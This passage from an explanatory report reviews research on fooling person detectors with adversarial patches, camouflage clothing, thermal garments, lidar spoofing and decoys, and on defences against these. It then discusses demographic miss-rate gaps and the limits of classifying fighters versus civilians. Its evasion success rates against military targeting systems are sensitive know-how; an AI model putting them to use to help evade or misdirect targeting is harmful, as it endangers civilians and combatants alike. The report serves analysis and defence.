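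The usual way of counting also overstates the attacker's success, because it treats a badly fitting box as a miss. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that many people counted as hidden still have a box around their head and shoulders, or several small boxes. A car would still brake for such a person, and a weapon could still fire at them. The paper proposes counting a person as hidden only if no box touches them. But its measure counts a whole image as a success if one person in it vanishes, which favours the attacker in crowded scenes. On seven sets of driving images, this measure lowered the success rate of one version of an earlier patch from 40% to 36% but raised that of another from 46% to 51%. These figures therefore don't show how much the usual count overstates the chance of hiding any one person. The 96%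 and the 61–79% in the table both use the usual count.

### Distance, angle and the view from a drone

Small patches are less effective than full outfits. Yan and colleagues tested a printed patch 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the wearer facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side. They ran 20 trials of each combination and reported high success rates, especially at 1 to 1.5 metres. They describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, which suggests how little this research resembles battlefield conditions.

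Bagley and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions. They mounted a screen on life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so that they could swap patches without changing anything else, and filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45 degrees to each side. The patches generally became less effective with distance, but the decline was erratic, with jumps that the researchers could not fully explain. On real people, the patches failed under most of the shifts and rotations the researchers tried.

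Detectors miss more people at a distance anyway, so distance also changes what counts as a success. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, their computed camouflage pattern hid the person in 95.9% of images at 3 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres, while the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%. The computed pattern's advantage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. In their physical test, the same design hid the wearer more than 90% of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

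Drones often look from much farther away and at much steeper angles. If each pixel covers 4 centimetres of ground, a 24-centimetre patch is six pixels across, and most of its detail is gone. Wang and colleagues simulated cameras up to 30 degrees above the horizontal, and Bagley and colleagues went up to 20 degrees, so neither tested a view from directly overhead. An attack drone comes close at the end of its flight, but at 30 metres per second it covers the last 15 metres in half a second. By then it has usually chosen its target, and a pattern that starts working so late may or may not make it break off the attack.

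### Models the attacker has not seen

An attacker may not have a copy of the detector, although a captured drone could supply one. Without a copy, the attacker has to design the pattern against other models and hope it also fools this one. In simulation, it often does. A pattern that Wang and colleagues designed against YOLOv8 hid the person from YOLOv5 in 75.8% of images, from the newer YOLO26 in 63.2%, and from FCOS, a differently built detector, in 97.2%.

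A pattern can also fail almost completely against a detector it was not designed to fool. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues with combined ordinary and thermal images, three patterns, each designed against a single detector, hid the person from YOLOv11 in at most 1% of images. The same patterns hid the person from another detector they were not designed against in 49% to 92% of images. An attacker cannot easily know in advance which of these cases applies. A pattern designed against several models at once worked much more reliably, hiding the person from four detectors not used in its design in 76% to 99% of images.

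Evidence from physical tests is scarcer and less favourable to the attacker. Bagley and colleagues designed their patches against YOLOv2, an old detector. In simulation, the patches transferred reasonably well to small models but little to the largest YOLOv5, whose average precision was 78 with the patches and 88 with a random pattern. They also ran the transfer tests physically, but write that the results were "not good enough to be reported". Unpublished failures like this probably make attacks look more effective in the published record than they are.

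These experiments all target dedicated detectors. None tests the larger models that handle images and text together, which might resist a pattern designed against a small detector or might have weaknesses of their own.

### Thermal cameras, lasers and combined sensors

A thermal camera does not detect printed colours, so a pattern that works only in visible light has no effect on it. The thermal clothes in the table instead change where the body's heat reaches the surface. The computed layout hid people almost 80% of the time, compared with about a quarter when the same material was placed at random. An earlier thermal outfit from the same group took seven people 15 days to make, but the newer one is easier to produce.

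Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can be spoofed more directly. An attacker can shine a laser at the sensor so that it records false returns, or place an object whose shape makes the model err. Zhu and colleagues list several demonstrations of both kinds. These come from research on self-driving cars and mostly involve cars and obstacles, so they show that such attacks can work but not how often they would succeed with people on a battlefield. The detector should be easier to fool about a person at long range, because the sensor records so few points on someone far away.

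Combining an ordinary camera with a thermal one forces an attacker to defeat two physical processes with one outfit, but the clothes designed for both cameras still defeated all three ways of combining them. The miss rate was 74% when the system merged the two images before analysing them, 77% when it merged the features that the model extracted from each, and 79% when it ran two detectors and merged their conclusions. Two separate YOLOv11 detectors missed fewer people, 61% with the ordinary camera and 64% with the thermal one. They were different models from the merged ones, so this does not prove that merging does harm, but it does not support treating merging as a defence in itself.

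Keeping the two detectors separate and accepting a report from either one could help more. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same person only 39% of the time. Clothes that target both cameras at once probably make the detectors fail together more often, though the joint rate can't exceed 61%. This approach also causes more false alarms, because a false report from either detector is accepted.

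Combining sensors makes a detector harder to fool, especially for an attacker who has prepared for only one of them. It defeats careless opponents, but a determined one can still succeed.

### Boxes, somersaults and decoys

People can also fool a detector without any of this mathematics. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people while Marines walked around in front of it. On the last day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

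This anecdote, which a DARPA official told Scharre, involved eight participants and a system trained on only a few days of data. A current detector would probably do better, and a week of training on somersaults and boxes would presumably have fixed those failures. Still, the Marines fooled the system without a copy of the model or special equipment, and any human guard would have noticed them giggling under the box. They exploited weaknesses that tests of pedestrian detectors already measure, since a box hides almost every joint and a somersault is a posture missing from the training data.

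The trial is relevant to protected persons because they can unintentionally look like the Marines did. A family carrying a mattress over their heads or a wounded man rolling towards a ditch presents the detector with the same problem. If an army responds by training its detector to classify moving boxes as enemy soldiers, it puts the family at greater risk.

Decoys make the system detect people who are not there. Training on mannequins helps detectors find people lying prone, but it can also make them more likely to report mannequins as people. The danger to civilians depends on where the decoy is placed, because a strike on a dummy beside a house can also hit the house. Measured success rates for human-shaped decoys are hard to find.

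### How well the defences work

Adversarial training has the best results so far. Developers add attacking patterns to the training images, recompute them as the model learns, and correct the model whenever it misses the person. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole image. They then attacked each defended Faster R-CNN detector with patterns designed against that defence. The table gives average precision, and the "no attack" column uses the same images as the 2019 patch test.

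| Defence | No attack | 2019 patch | Repeating print on clothes | Camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi, which removes patches | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

This training lowered the score on unaltered images by less than one point and took about as long as usual. But the choice of training attacks was critical. When Li and colleagues trained on square patches alone, the detector scored less than 2 against either type of clothing. The benefit also varied between models. DN-DETR, a more recent detector, scored only 16.8 against the repeating print. Nearly all of these tests were simulations. The physical check used four existing videos, and the trained detector found the wearer in most frames.

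Zhang and colleagues showed that adversarial training works much less well against clothes designed to beat it. An earlier form of this training cut the miss rate from 96% to 5% when the clothes were designed without considering that defence, but the miss rate rose to 77% when they were designed against it. They then designed one outfit against three versions of the detector together: one undefended, one with adversarial training, and one that limits unusually strong internal signals. This outfit beat all nine defences they tried, with miss rates from 65% to 98%. PBCAT was not among the nine, so its performance against this outfit is unknown.

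Other defences look for the patch and remove it before the detector sees the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of these methods on 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision under attack was 30.7. The best method, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 and took about 70 milliseconds per image. PAD reached 76.1 but took around 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving weapon.

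PAD had a worse problem in the physical test, which used 30 printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres. It tended to mistake people for patches and erase them from the image, so the detector missed them. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with SAC, another removal method. When they dressed a simulated person in a harmless random print, SAC lowered the detector's average precision from 88.5 to 48.5. A civilian in boldly patterned clothes who isn't trying to deceive anyone might therefore go undetected because of the defence.

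Patch removal also depends on the attack looking like a patch. SAC and NAPGuard were among the better methods in some of the tests by Zheng and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues found that they made no difference against full clothing. The detector missed 96% with or without them. Another defence protected well against the standard square test patch, which is roughly 38 centimetres wide on a person 1.8 metres tall, but its benefit vanished at about 57 centimetres when the attacker had designed the patch against it. More varied training data helps. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on many kinds of patch, the detector's score against an unfamiliar T-shirt design rose from 34 to 64.

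Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee that no patch within stated limits can hide the person. One of them, ObjectSeeker, analyses many versions of the image with different parts removed, so that at least some versions leave out the patch. Unlike the other methods, it offers a guarantee that holds whatever the pattern looks like and however much the attacker knows. But the guarantee covers only a set number of patches up to a set size, which excludes a full outfit, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. Ordinary performance was also lower. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues with one patch in the scene, YOLOv3 scored 69 with ObjectSeeker and 87 with NutNet.

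### Posing as protected, or making others look like targets

There is plenty of evidence on hiding from detectors, but a fighter who hides mainly harms the army looking for him. The danger to protected persons is indirect. An army that keeps missing fighters may lower its detection threshold, which causes more false alarms. Civilians who wear clothes that fool detectors to avoid cameras would also be missing from any automated estimate of how many people a strike will harm.

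These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether a fighter could pass as protected. They test patterns that stop the detector from reporting a person, whereas an impostor needs the detector to report a person and a later model to label that person a civilian. The simplest way to achieve this is to wear civilian clothes and carry the rifle under a coat, which would often fool a human too. Feigned surrender and forged emblems serve the same purpose. An opponent who displays the right visible signs would probably fool a model that relies on them, but this is an inference from how such models work. Nobody in this literature has measured how often it happens.

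There is slightly more evidence that an attacker could make protected people look like targets, though each experiment shows only part of such an attack. Zheng and colleagues distinguish hiding patches from "appearing" patches, which a detector mistakes for a real object. Clothes can have a similar effect by accident. When Wang and colleagues spread one earlier patch over a whole outfit, the detector made so many false reports of people that about 11 in 12 reports were wrong. A pattern can also make a model label a harmless object as a weapon, as when a classifier labelled the 3-D printed turtle a rifle. None of these experiments made a system classify a real bystander as a fighter.

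Such an attack would be harder in that the attacker has to get the pattern onto people or objects that someone else controls. But it would be easier in that it doesn't have to work for as long. A fighter who hides has to stay hidden in frame after frame, whereas a bystander is in danger as soon as the system has misclassified enough frames to fire, which might take less than a second. The scores reported for the defences above offer little reassurance here, because they measure whether a detector still finds a person who is trying to hide. A system that abstains when its sensors disagree would protect some bystanders, but it would also protect any fighter who learns how to make them disagree.

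## Does it work equally well for different groups of people?

No, detectors in a large study of street images missed 44% of children and 24% of adults. They missed men and women at similar rates by day, and the average gap between people with lighter and darker skin was small. Almost nobody has published measurements for people who use wheelchairs or crutches, or for military systems, so experts mostly infer those risks from civilian cases.

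Gaps like these matter more under demographic shift, when the people a model is used on differ from those in its training data. A detector that often misses children will perform worse in a crowded residential district than in the business district where its developers tested it. A strike there could kill children whom the estimate of civilian harm left out.

### Why errors fall unequally

One reason a model can work less well for some groups is that it was trained on too few images of them. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and a group that appears in 1% of the images contributes little to that total, so the model may never learn what people in that group look like. Adding more images of the group usually helps.

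Physical differences can make detection less accurate for some groups even when training data are plentiful. At the same distance, a child 1.1 metres tall covers about 40% as many pixels as a 1.75-metre adult with the same proportions. Dark clothes or dark skin against a dark background can reduce contrast. In both cases the sensor records less information about the person, so a closer or better camera may help more than extra training images.

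Labels that encode a stereotype are harder to deal with. If annotators systematically mislabelled people from one group, a model that learns perfectly from those labels will repeat the mistake. A better camera or more images labelled in the same way won't fix this. An ordinary test won't reveal it either, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

### Age and gender

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) compared 33 mostly older detection methods. On average, they missed children 1.3 times as often as adults. Twenty-four of them missed women more often than men, but the overall gender gap was not statistically significant.

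Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran a larger test with eight newer detectors, four of them general-purpose and four built for pedestrians. They used 8,311 images from vehicles in Europe and the United States. Two annotators independently labelled each pedestrian's apparent age and gender, and a third person settled disagreements. The skin-tone labels already existed, but only for the American images. The study covered pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so these are fairly easy cases. The table gives miss rates averaged over the eight detectors:

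| Group | People | Missed overall | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 8,805 | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 7,265 | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The age gap is the most consistent result. Children had a significantly higher miss rate than adults in 30 of 32 comparisons, which covered eight detectors on four sets of images. The night-time figure for children is less certain than the others because it comes from only about 70 children.

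Height probably explains much of the age gap. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tended to have small boxes, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) provide better evidence in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, which tested the DETR detector in a driving simulator. DETR detected small bodies less well overall, but the difference in its confidence disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. If the detector hadn't learned to recognize children, it should have had trouble with them at close range too.

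The rarity of children in the data may still contribute to the gap, since they made up only 3% of the people with age labels. Li and colleagues found that the gap barely changed when they removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, but they did not retrain the detectors, so the result doesn't show whether the detectors had seen too few children in training. A size control like the one Khoshkdahan and colleagues used for posture would help separate the effect of rarity from that of size.

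The gender gap was negligible by day and 3.4 percentage points at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. The study did not test why, but possible reasons include women's lower average height and differences in clothing.

### Why studies of skin tone disagree

The average skin-tone gap in the table is near zero, but the results differ between detectors. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed people with darker skin more often, by 1 to 3 points, though none of those gaps was significant. The choice of detector therefore affects which group appears to be worse off. The paper's title also changed from an earlier version, which was called *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*.

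The choice of images can also change the result. Pathiraja and colleagues ran the detector DETR on FACET, a collection of 32,000 photographs in which annotators had rated people's skin tone on a ten-point scale. On the full collection, the detector did best on people with the lightest skin and worst on those with the darkest. FACET has far fewer people with dark skin, so the researchers then drew 1,000 images for each skin tone. The detector still found a larger share of people with lighter skin, but there was no clear gap in its confidence.

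The researchers then kept only photographs in which everybody had the same skin tone, and the detector did better on people with darker skin by almost every measure. They suggest that when several groups appear together, the detector spreads its candidate boxes and confidence unevenly among them. Another possible explanation is that this filter removes many crowded scenes, which are harder for other reasons. In the simulator, where they could compare figures in similar clothes, skin tone and gender made little difference. But they had only one figure per skin-tone category, so this is weak evidence that no gap exists.

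The largest gap in average recall between body sizes was 9.5 points in clear simulated weather and 5.0 in the densest fog. The gap shrank because the detector did worse on everyone, so a small gap between groups is reassuring only if the miss rates are also low.

The best recent check, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), ran the newer detector YOLO11-l on FACET and a second collection, Phase. It found generally small differences by gender, ethnicity and skin tone, with slightly better recall for darker skin. That detector is therefore unlikely to have a large skin-tone gap in ordinary photographs. But the check did not cover age, so the evidence for the age gap, which is the largest, still comes from older models.

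Software that works with faces has a worse record. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that earlier studies of face detection had conflicting results on gender but consistently found that detectors do worse on people with darker skin. A face detector depends much more on skin than a body detector, which can use a person's whole outline, most of which is clothing.

Differences in accuracy between groups can also be larger when images are poor. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested systems that judge whether two images show the same person. On passport photographs, differences between groups were negligible. On CCTV stills and video, the systems wrongly matched two different people at two to three times the average rate when the faces were South and Southeast Asian, Indonesian or Afro-Caribbean, and at a rate close to zero when they were European.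 An army that used such software to look for a known fighter could mistake a civilian for him, and its images would usually be more like CCTV than passport photographs.

### What an average of 95% can hide

Suppose that a detector processes 1,000 people, 950 from a majority and 50 from a minority. It misses 35 people from the majority and 15 from the minority. (These numbers are invented.)

- **Overall miss rate:** (35 + 15) / 1,000 = 5%
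- **Majority miss rate:** 35 / 950 = 3.7%
- **Minority miss rate:** 15 / 50 = 30%

The detector finds 95% of people overall but misses 30% of the minority, which is six times the average miss rate. The minority makes up only 5% of the people, so a detector that found everyone in the majority and nobody in the minority would also score 95%.

If an army uses the same detector where the minority makes up 15% of the population, and the miss rates within each group stay the same, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 7.6%. The average from the original test therefore no longer applies.

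Faster R-CNN, a real detector in the study by Li and colleagues, comes close to this example. It found 94% of all the people with age labels, but it missed 26.1% of children, compared with 5.2% of adults. The miss rate for children was about 4.5 times its overall miss rate.

Comparing detectors by the ratio of their miss rates can also mislead. PRNet, another of the eight detectors, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, which is more than twice as many children as Faster R-CNN missed. Yet PRNet looks fairer by ratio, because its miss rate for children was only 1.4 times its rate for adults, compared with five times for Faster R-CNN. A buyer therefore needs the miss rate for each group as well as the gap between them.

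### Wheelchairs, crutches and unexpected movement

Testers can't calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users if nobody has marked them in the test images. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) point out in *PMMA* that standard driving datasets such as KITTI do not separate pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. Li and colleagues left disability out of their study because they thought annotators could not identify it consistently in images from a car's camera.

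The specialised data are limited. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images that includes people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. Liu and colleagues collected about 28,000 outdoor images of people with wheelchairs, canes and walkers, but they filmed them all in one car park on one day, using graduate students who pretended to need the aids. Neither dataset has a category for people with prostheses.

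After training on the new images, the best of seven detectors reached an average precision of 49.5 out of 100. The detectors also had to sort people into nine categories, such as someone pushing an empty wheelchair, and lost points if they found a person but chose the wrong category. The score therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary detector would miss a wheelchair user.

War makes this lack of evidence more serious. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites figures suggesting that people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during conflict. Data from before a war would therefore under-represent their share of the wartime population, even if developers had sampled perfectly.

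The report warns of a different error in systems that classify behaviour. If the training data contain few people with sensory, intellectual or psychosocial impairments, a system may interpret shouting or a lack of response as hostile. For example, a deaf man who keeps walking after a shouted warning could appear to be ignoring it. The warning is a reasonable inference from how such models learn, but SIPRI reports no test of how often the error happens.

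### Clothing, tools and customs

*Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler, 2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a regional skew in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images that was central to the development of computer vision. More than half of its images came from the United States and Britain, and less than 3% from China and India. Models trained on it labelled a white woman in a white wedding dress as a bride, but a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art.

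A current model would probably recognise the sari, because developers now train on much larger and more varied datasets. But military data are harder to find on the internet, and uniforms, weapons and civilian dress vary between regions. A model that learned to associate a style of head covering with fighters in one war could mistake farmers who wear it in another war for fighters.

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) calls errors from such mismatches "transfer-context bias" and gives the example of a threat-detection tool trained on rural areas that becomes inaccurate in a city. Local customs can cause the same problem. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the examples of a system that treats groups of armed men as targets and so picks out hunters or people at a festival, and one that treats prepaid phone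 cards as a sign of enemy status where migrant workers commonly use them.

### How "adult man" comes to mean "fighter"

Chandler considers what would happen if developers trained a model on data from the war in Afghanistan, where age and gender influenced whom armed forces treated as an acceptable target. The model would probably learn that men of fighting age are possible targets and that women and children are not, turning a judgement people made in one conflict into a general rule.

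Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a village has 100 adult men, 10 of whom are fighters, and that analysts recorded 40 of the men as fighters, including the real 10. A model that reproduced these records perfectly would score 100% when tested against them, but it would misclassify 30 of the 90 civilian men as fighters. To discover this, a tester would need independent evidence of who the men were, which the analysts lacked.

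Deleting gender from the data does not solve the problem, because a model can infer gender from height, clothing or gait. Blanchard and Bruun add that even accurate records can mislead. If an army watched one district more closely than others, it will have found more fighters there, and a model trained on its records may learn to treat living in that district as evidence that someone is a fighter.

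Nobody has published a measurement of this effect in a targeting system. SIPRI based its findings on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. Chandler notes that there is far less research on bias in military AI than in civilian AI. Even so, a model trained on mistaken labels will tend to reproduce them. How often this would get a civilian killed depends on the quality of the records and on what other evidence an army requires before it attacks.

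### Reducing the gaps

Lawyers disagree about when such bias breaks the law. Some experts SIPRI cites believe IHL gives armies broad discretion in designing target profiles, while others think very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each target in context. IHL also prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination by race, sex and similar characteristics, but it is unclear whether this applies to attacks as well as to the treatment of prisoners. SIPRI argues that failing to take reasonable steps against foreseeable bias could breach the duty to take precautions, even if nobody intended the harm. Researchers have reported the gap for children since at least 2019, so an army would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

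Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, which excludes people. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (March 2026) reports on a Geneva meeting where 36 experts discussed a less restrictive approach, which applies gender analysis to help armies use these systems lawfully.

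Developers can reduce some gaps by collecting data that match the population where an army will use the system. However, many military systems build on general models from private companies, which may not know where an army will use them. Bruun and Bo also warn that collecting such data can require more surveillance of local people. For example, an army would have to film a particular town's children and wheelchair users before it could show that its detector finds them.

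## Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian?

Current models can often tell military uniforms from ordinary clothes and spot rifles. A uniform or a rifle is evidence that a person is a fighter, and in some wars it is good evidence. But the published tests only compare a model's labels with those of human annotators, so they cannot detect mistakes that the model and the annotators share.

Some military research does not distinguish fighters from civilians. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests publicly available models on new military images, but uses only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". A soldier and a shopkeeper both count as a person, and a tank is in the same class as a bus. The researchers merged the classes so that they could evaluate models trained on civilian images.

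### What "soldier" means in a dataset

A model learns the meaning of "soldier" from whatever images its developers label that way. Shatnawi (2026), in *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset*, offers images of tanks, drones, soldiers and "people". An earlier version, *Military objects in military environments* (2025), described the people as civilians. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, used KIIT-MiTA, a set of military scenes photographed from drones. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, used the larger Military Assets Dataset. The table gives average precision out of 100:

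| Dataset | Images | Labels for people | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shatnawi | 7,985 | Soldier, people | 89.6 across all four classes |
| KIIT-MiTA | 1,700 | Soldier | 60 to 70 across all seven classes |
| Military Assets Dataset | 26,315 | Soldier, camouflaged soldier, civilian | 94.3, 93.5 and 87.2 |

None of these figures gives the share of civilians whom the model labels as soldiers. Average precision for "soldier" falls whenever the model mislabels something as a soldier, whether a bush or a civilian, but only the second mistake turns a civilian into a target. Al-Omari and colleagues show that "civilian" had the second-lowest score of their 12 classes, above only "trench", but they don't report what the model confused civilians with.

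These scores also depend heavily on the model. Al-Omari and colleagues ran a large detector on a powerful graphics card, but a cheap drone is more likely to carry a small model like datasidahmed's *Military Object Detection*. That public model, which has the same 12 labels, reaches an average precision of about 72, and its developer warns against basing any consequential decision on its detections alone.

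KIIT-MiTA has no label for civilians, so a detector trained on it can only report a villager as a soldier or not report them at all, and its scores don't show which it would do. Shuvo and colleagues also simulated the harder conditions in their study. Their "thermal" images are ordinary photographs that software turned grey and then recoloured, so they contain no information about heat. The score was 60 on the grey images but 70 on "night vision" images, which were made by brightening grey images and tinting them green. Since the tint adds no information, this gap can't be used to judge how well the detector would work at night.

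*Federated Learning for Object Detection* (Sherpa.ai, 2026) divided the KIIT-MiTA training images among four simulated drones so that each had a different mix of targets. The best model scored 73 when trained on all the images, but only 47 on average when trained on one drone's share. Part of this drop comes from having fewer images. Still, the result suggests that an army shouldn't rely on a detector trained only on what a few of its drones filmed.

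### What the model could be using instead

In Shatnawi's dataset, all 982 original images of soldiers come from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which lets users dress characters in military gear. The images of people come from a public image library and are presumably photographs. A model could therefore separate the two classes by distinguishing game graphics from photographs, without using the uniforms. The test images come from the same pool, so this shortcut would raise the model's test score. Nobody has shown that the model uses this shortcut, but an easy test would be to dress some game characters as farmers and count how many the model labels "soldier".

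Shatnawi also selected the images of people to be "visually distinct from the soldier class". This makes the classes easier to learn but tends to exclude the people a model is most likely to misclassify, such as a civilian in a camouflage jacket.

A model may also use the background of an image as a shortcut. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which studies vehicle classification, notes that images of military vehicles have less varied surroundings than images of dogs. If the same is true of images of soldiers, a model could label a family sheltering in a trench as soldiers.

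Adding civilians to the training data helps only if they appear in settings similar to those of the military subjects. *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV* (Solovei, 2025) merges public datasets of military vehicles and adds others with civilian people and vehicles "to address ethical concerns". But when civilians and military subjects come from different collections, the camera, its height and the landscape may differ along with the clothes, and the model may learn to rely on those differences. Developers could avoid this by filming the same people in the same places in both civilian and military clothing. The model would then recognise military clothing more reliably, but clothing is still only a proxy for status.

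### Uniforms

Uniforms are the best visible proxy for whether someone is a fighter. In a war between regular armies, most soldiers near the front wear uniforms, and few civilians there wear anything similar. A reliable uniform detector would therefore classify most people there as the law does.

The detector would do much worse in an insurgency, where fighters often dress like everyone else. It would miss these fighters and could flag hunters, police officers and people in second-hand army jackets.

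Some people in genuine military uniforms are protected too. Medics and chaplains often wear the same camouflage as the infantry, with an armband to mark their role. In an image where each pixel covers 4 centimetres, an armband 10 centimetres wide is only two or three pixels across. Prisoners and wounded soldiers are also protected, and they usually keep their uniforms on.

In the datasets above, the label "soldier" also doesn't distinguish enemy soldiers from friendly soldiers or from UN peacekeepers, whom IHL protects unless they become involved in the fighting. A model could learn to recognise particular uniforms, but opposing armies sometimes wear similar ones, and mud or a winter coat can hide the difference.

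### Weapons

Firing a weapon at soldiers is strong evidence that someone is a fighter, but only carrying one is much weaker evidence. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect livestock, and a guard may carry one to keep thieves out of a warehouse. Neither loses protection by doing so, although the guard could lose it by defending a military base against enemy troops. Medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A soldier operating a drone may be holding only a controller, but is still a lawful target.

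Suppose a valley has 50 fighters, 30 of whom carry rifles openly, and 170 civilians who carry rifles to protect their animals or shops. (These numbers are invented.) A perfect rifle detector would flag 200 people, and 85% of them would be civilians. It would also miss 40% of the fighters.

An early system shows how easily developers can turn the detection of a gun into a claim about the person. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (Sawarkar, Chaudhari et al., 2016) describes a ground robot that streamed video to an operator's headset. Software found each person, cropped the image around them and passed it to a model trained to recognise guns. If the model found a gun, the headset marked the person with a red box as a "probable terrorist"; otherwise, it marked them with a green box as a "civilian". A number above the box was presented as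 the probability that the person was a terrorist, although the model had only estimated whether they had a gun.

The model was wrong 40% of the time on noisy video. A current model would recognise guns much better, but "terrorist" would be no more accurate as a description of an armed person. Sawarkar and colleagues acknowledged that their system treated anyone with a gun as a threat, and suggested that a later version could distinguish armed servicemen from unknown armed people. They also left the final decision to the operator.

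Classifiers can make mistakes even in recognising weapons. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German sensor company and a research institute, tests a ship classifier on a photograph of a whaling boat. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", a fairly civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. The researchers then hid random parts of the image, recorded how the scores changed, and found that the boat's harpoon, a working tool, had raised the military score. This is only one photograph, which the researchers chose to illustrate the problem.

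Commercial gun detectors have made similar mistakes with people. In October 2025, a system at Kenwood High School in Maryland flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible firearm, and armed police handcuffed and searched the student, Taki Allen (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). School safety officials had quickly determined that there was no weapon. Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) attributes the handcuffing to miscommunication among administrators after the alert. Another false alarm from the same company's system led police to search nearby Parkville High School on 7 November (Gwilliam, *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*, 2025).

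Two incidents are too few to show how often such systems fail. But the Kenwood case shows that human review may not prevent harm even when the reviewers reach the right answer, because armed responders also have to receive that answer in time.

Developers can reduce these false alarms by training on harmless objects that look like weapons. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a detector whose training data include images of people's phones, wallets, banknotes and cards with no weapon marked. The training process penalises the model for reporting a weapon in any of these images. This should help with phones and wallets, but the list doesn't include crisp packets, crutches or spades. The detector also groups firearms, blades and blunt objects into a single "weapon" class, so it couldn't distinguish a man with a rifle from one with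 a machete for cutting crops.

### Company and movement

People often seen with fighters are more likely to be fighters themselves. If a man trains with an armed group every day and sleeps in its barracks, he is probably a member. A single image of someone standing beside fighters is much weaker evidence, because cooks, journalists, relatives and captives stand beside them too. Civilians keep their protection under IHL even when fighters are among them. The 2016 robot was meant to help separate terrorists from hostages, but a rule based on proximity would do this badly because hostages are usually close to their captors.

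Movement can be useful evidence when it is part of an attack, such as a group advancing on a position while shooting, but direction and speed alone are ambiguous. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe an imagined military camp where an aircraft tracks everything that moves nearby. The software detects a group approaching and gives "playing" and "running" similar scores, with "digging" only slightly lower. Close-up cameras then show that the group is children playing. In the same scenario, a truck turns towards the camp, the cameras show armed people on it, and the software raises the threat level.

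The scenario reasonably supports using machines to decide where a person should look, because the aircraft covers several square kilometres and the better cameras correct its first identification. It doesn't show how often the correction would work in practice. The armed people on the truck could also be guards escorting a delivery, since their speed and rifles wouldn't rule that out.

Requiring several clues at once reduces errors only if the clues fail for different people. Suppose 10% of civilians in an area wear camouflage and 10% carry a rifle. If the two were independent, only 1% would do both. But if nearly all of these people are hunters who do both, almost 10% of civilians would still match, and many would also be moving slowly through the trees.

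### Violence from posture

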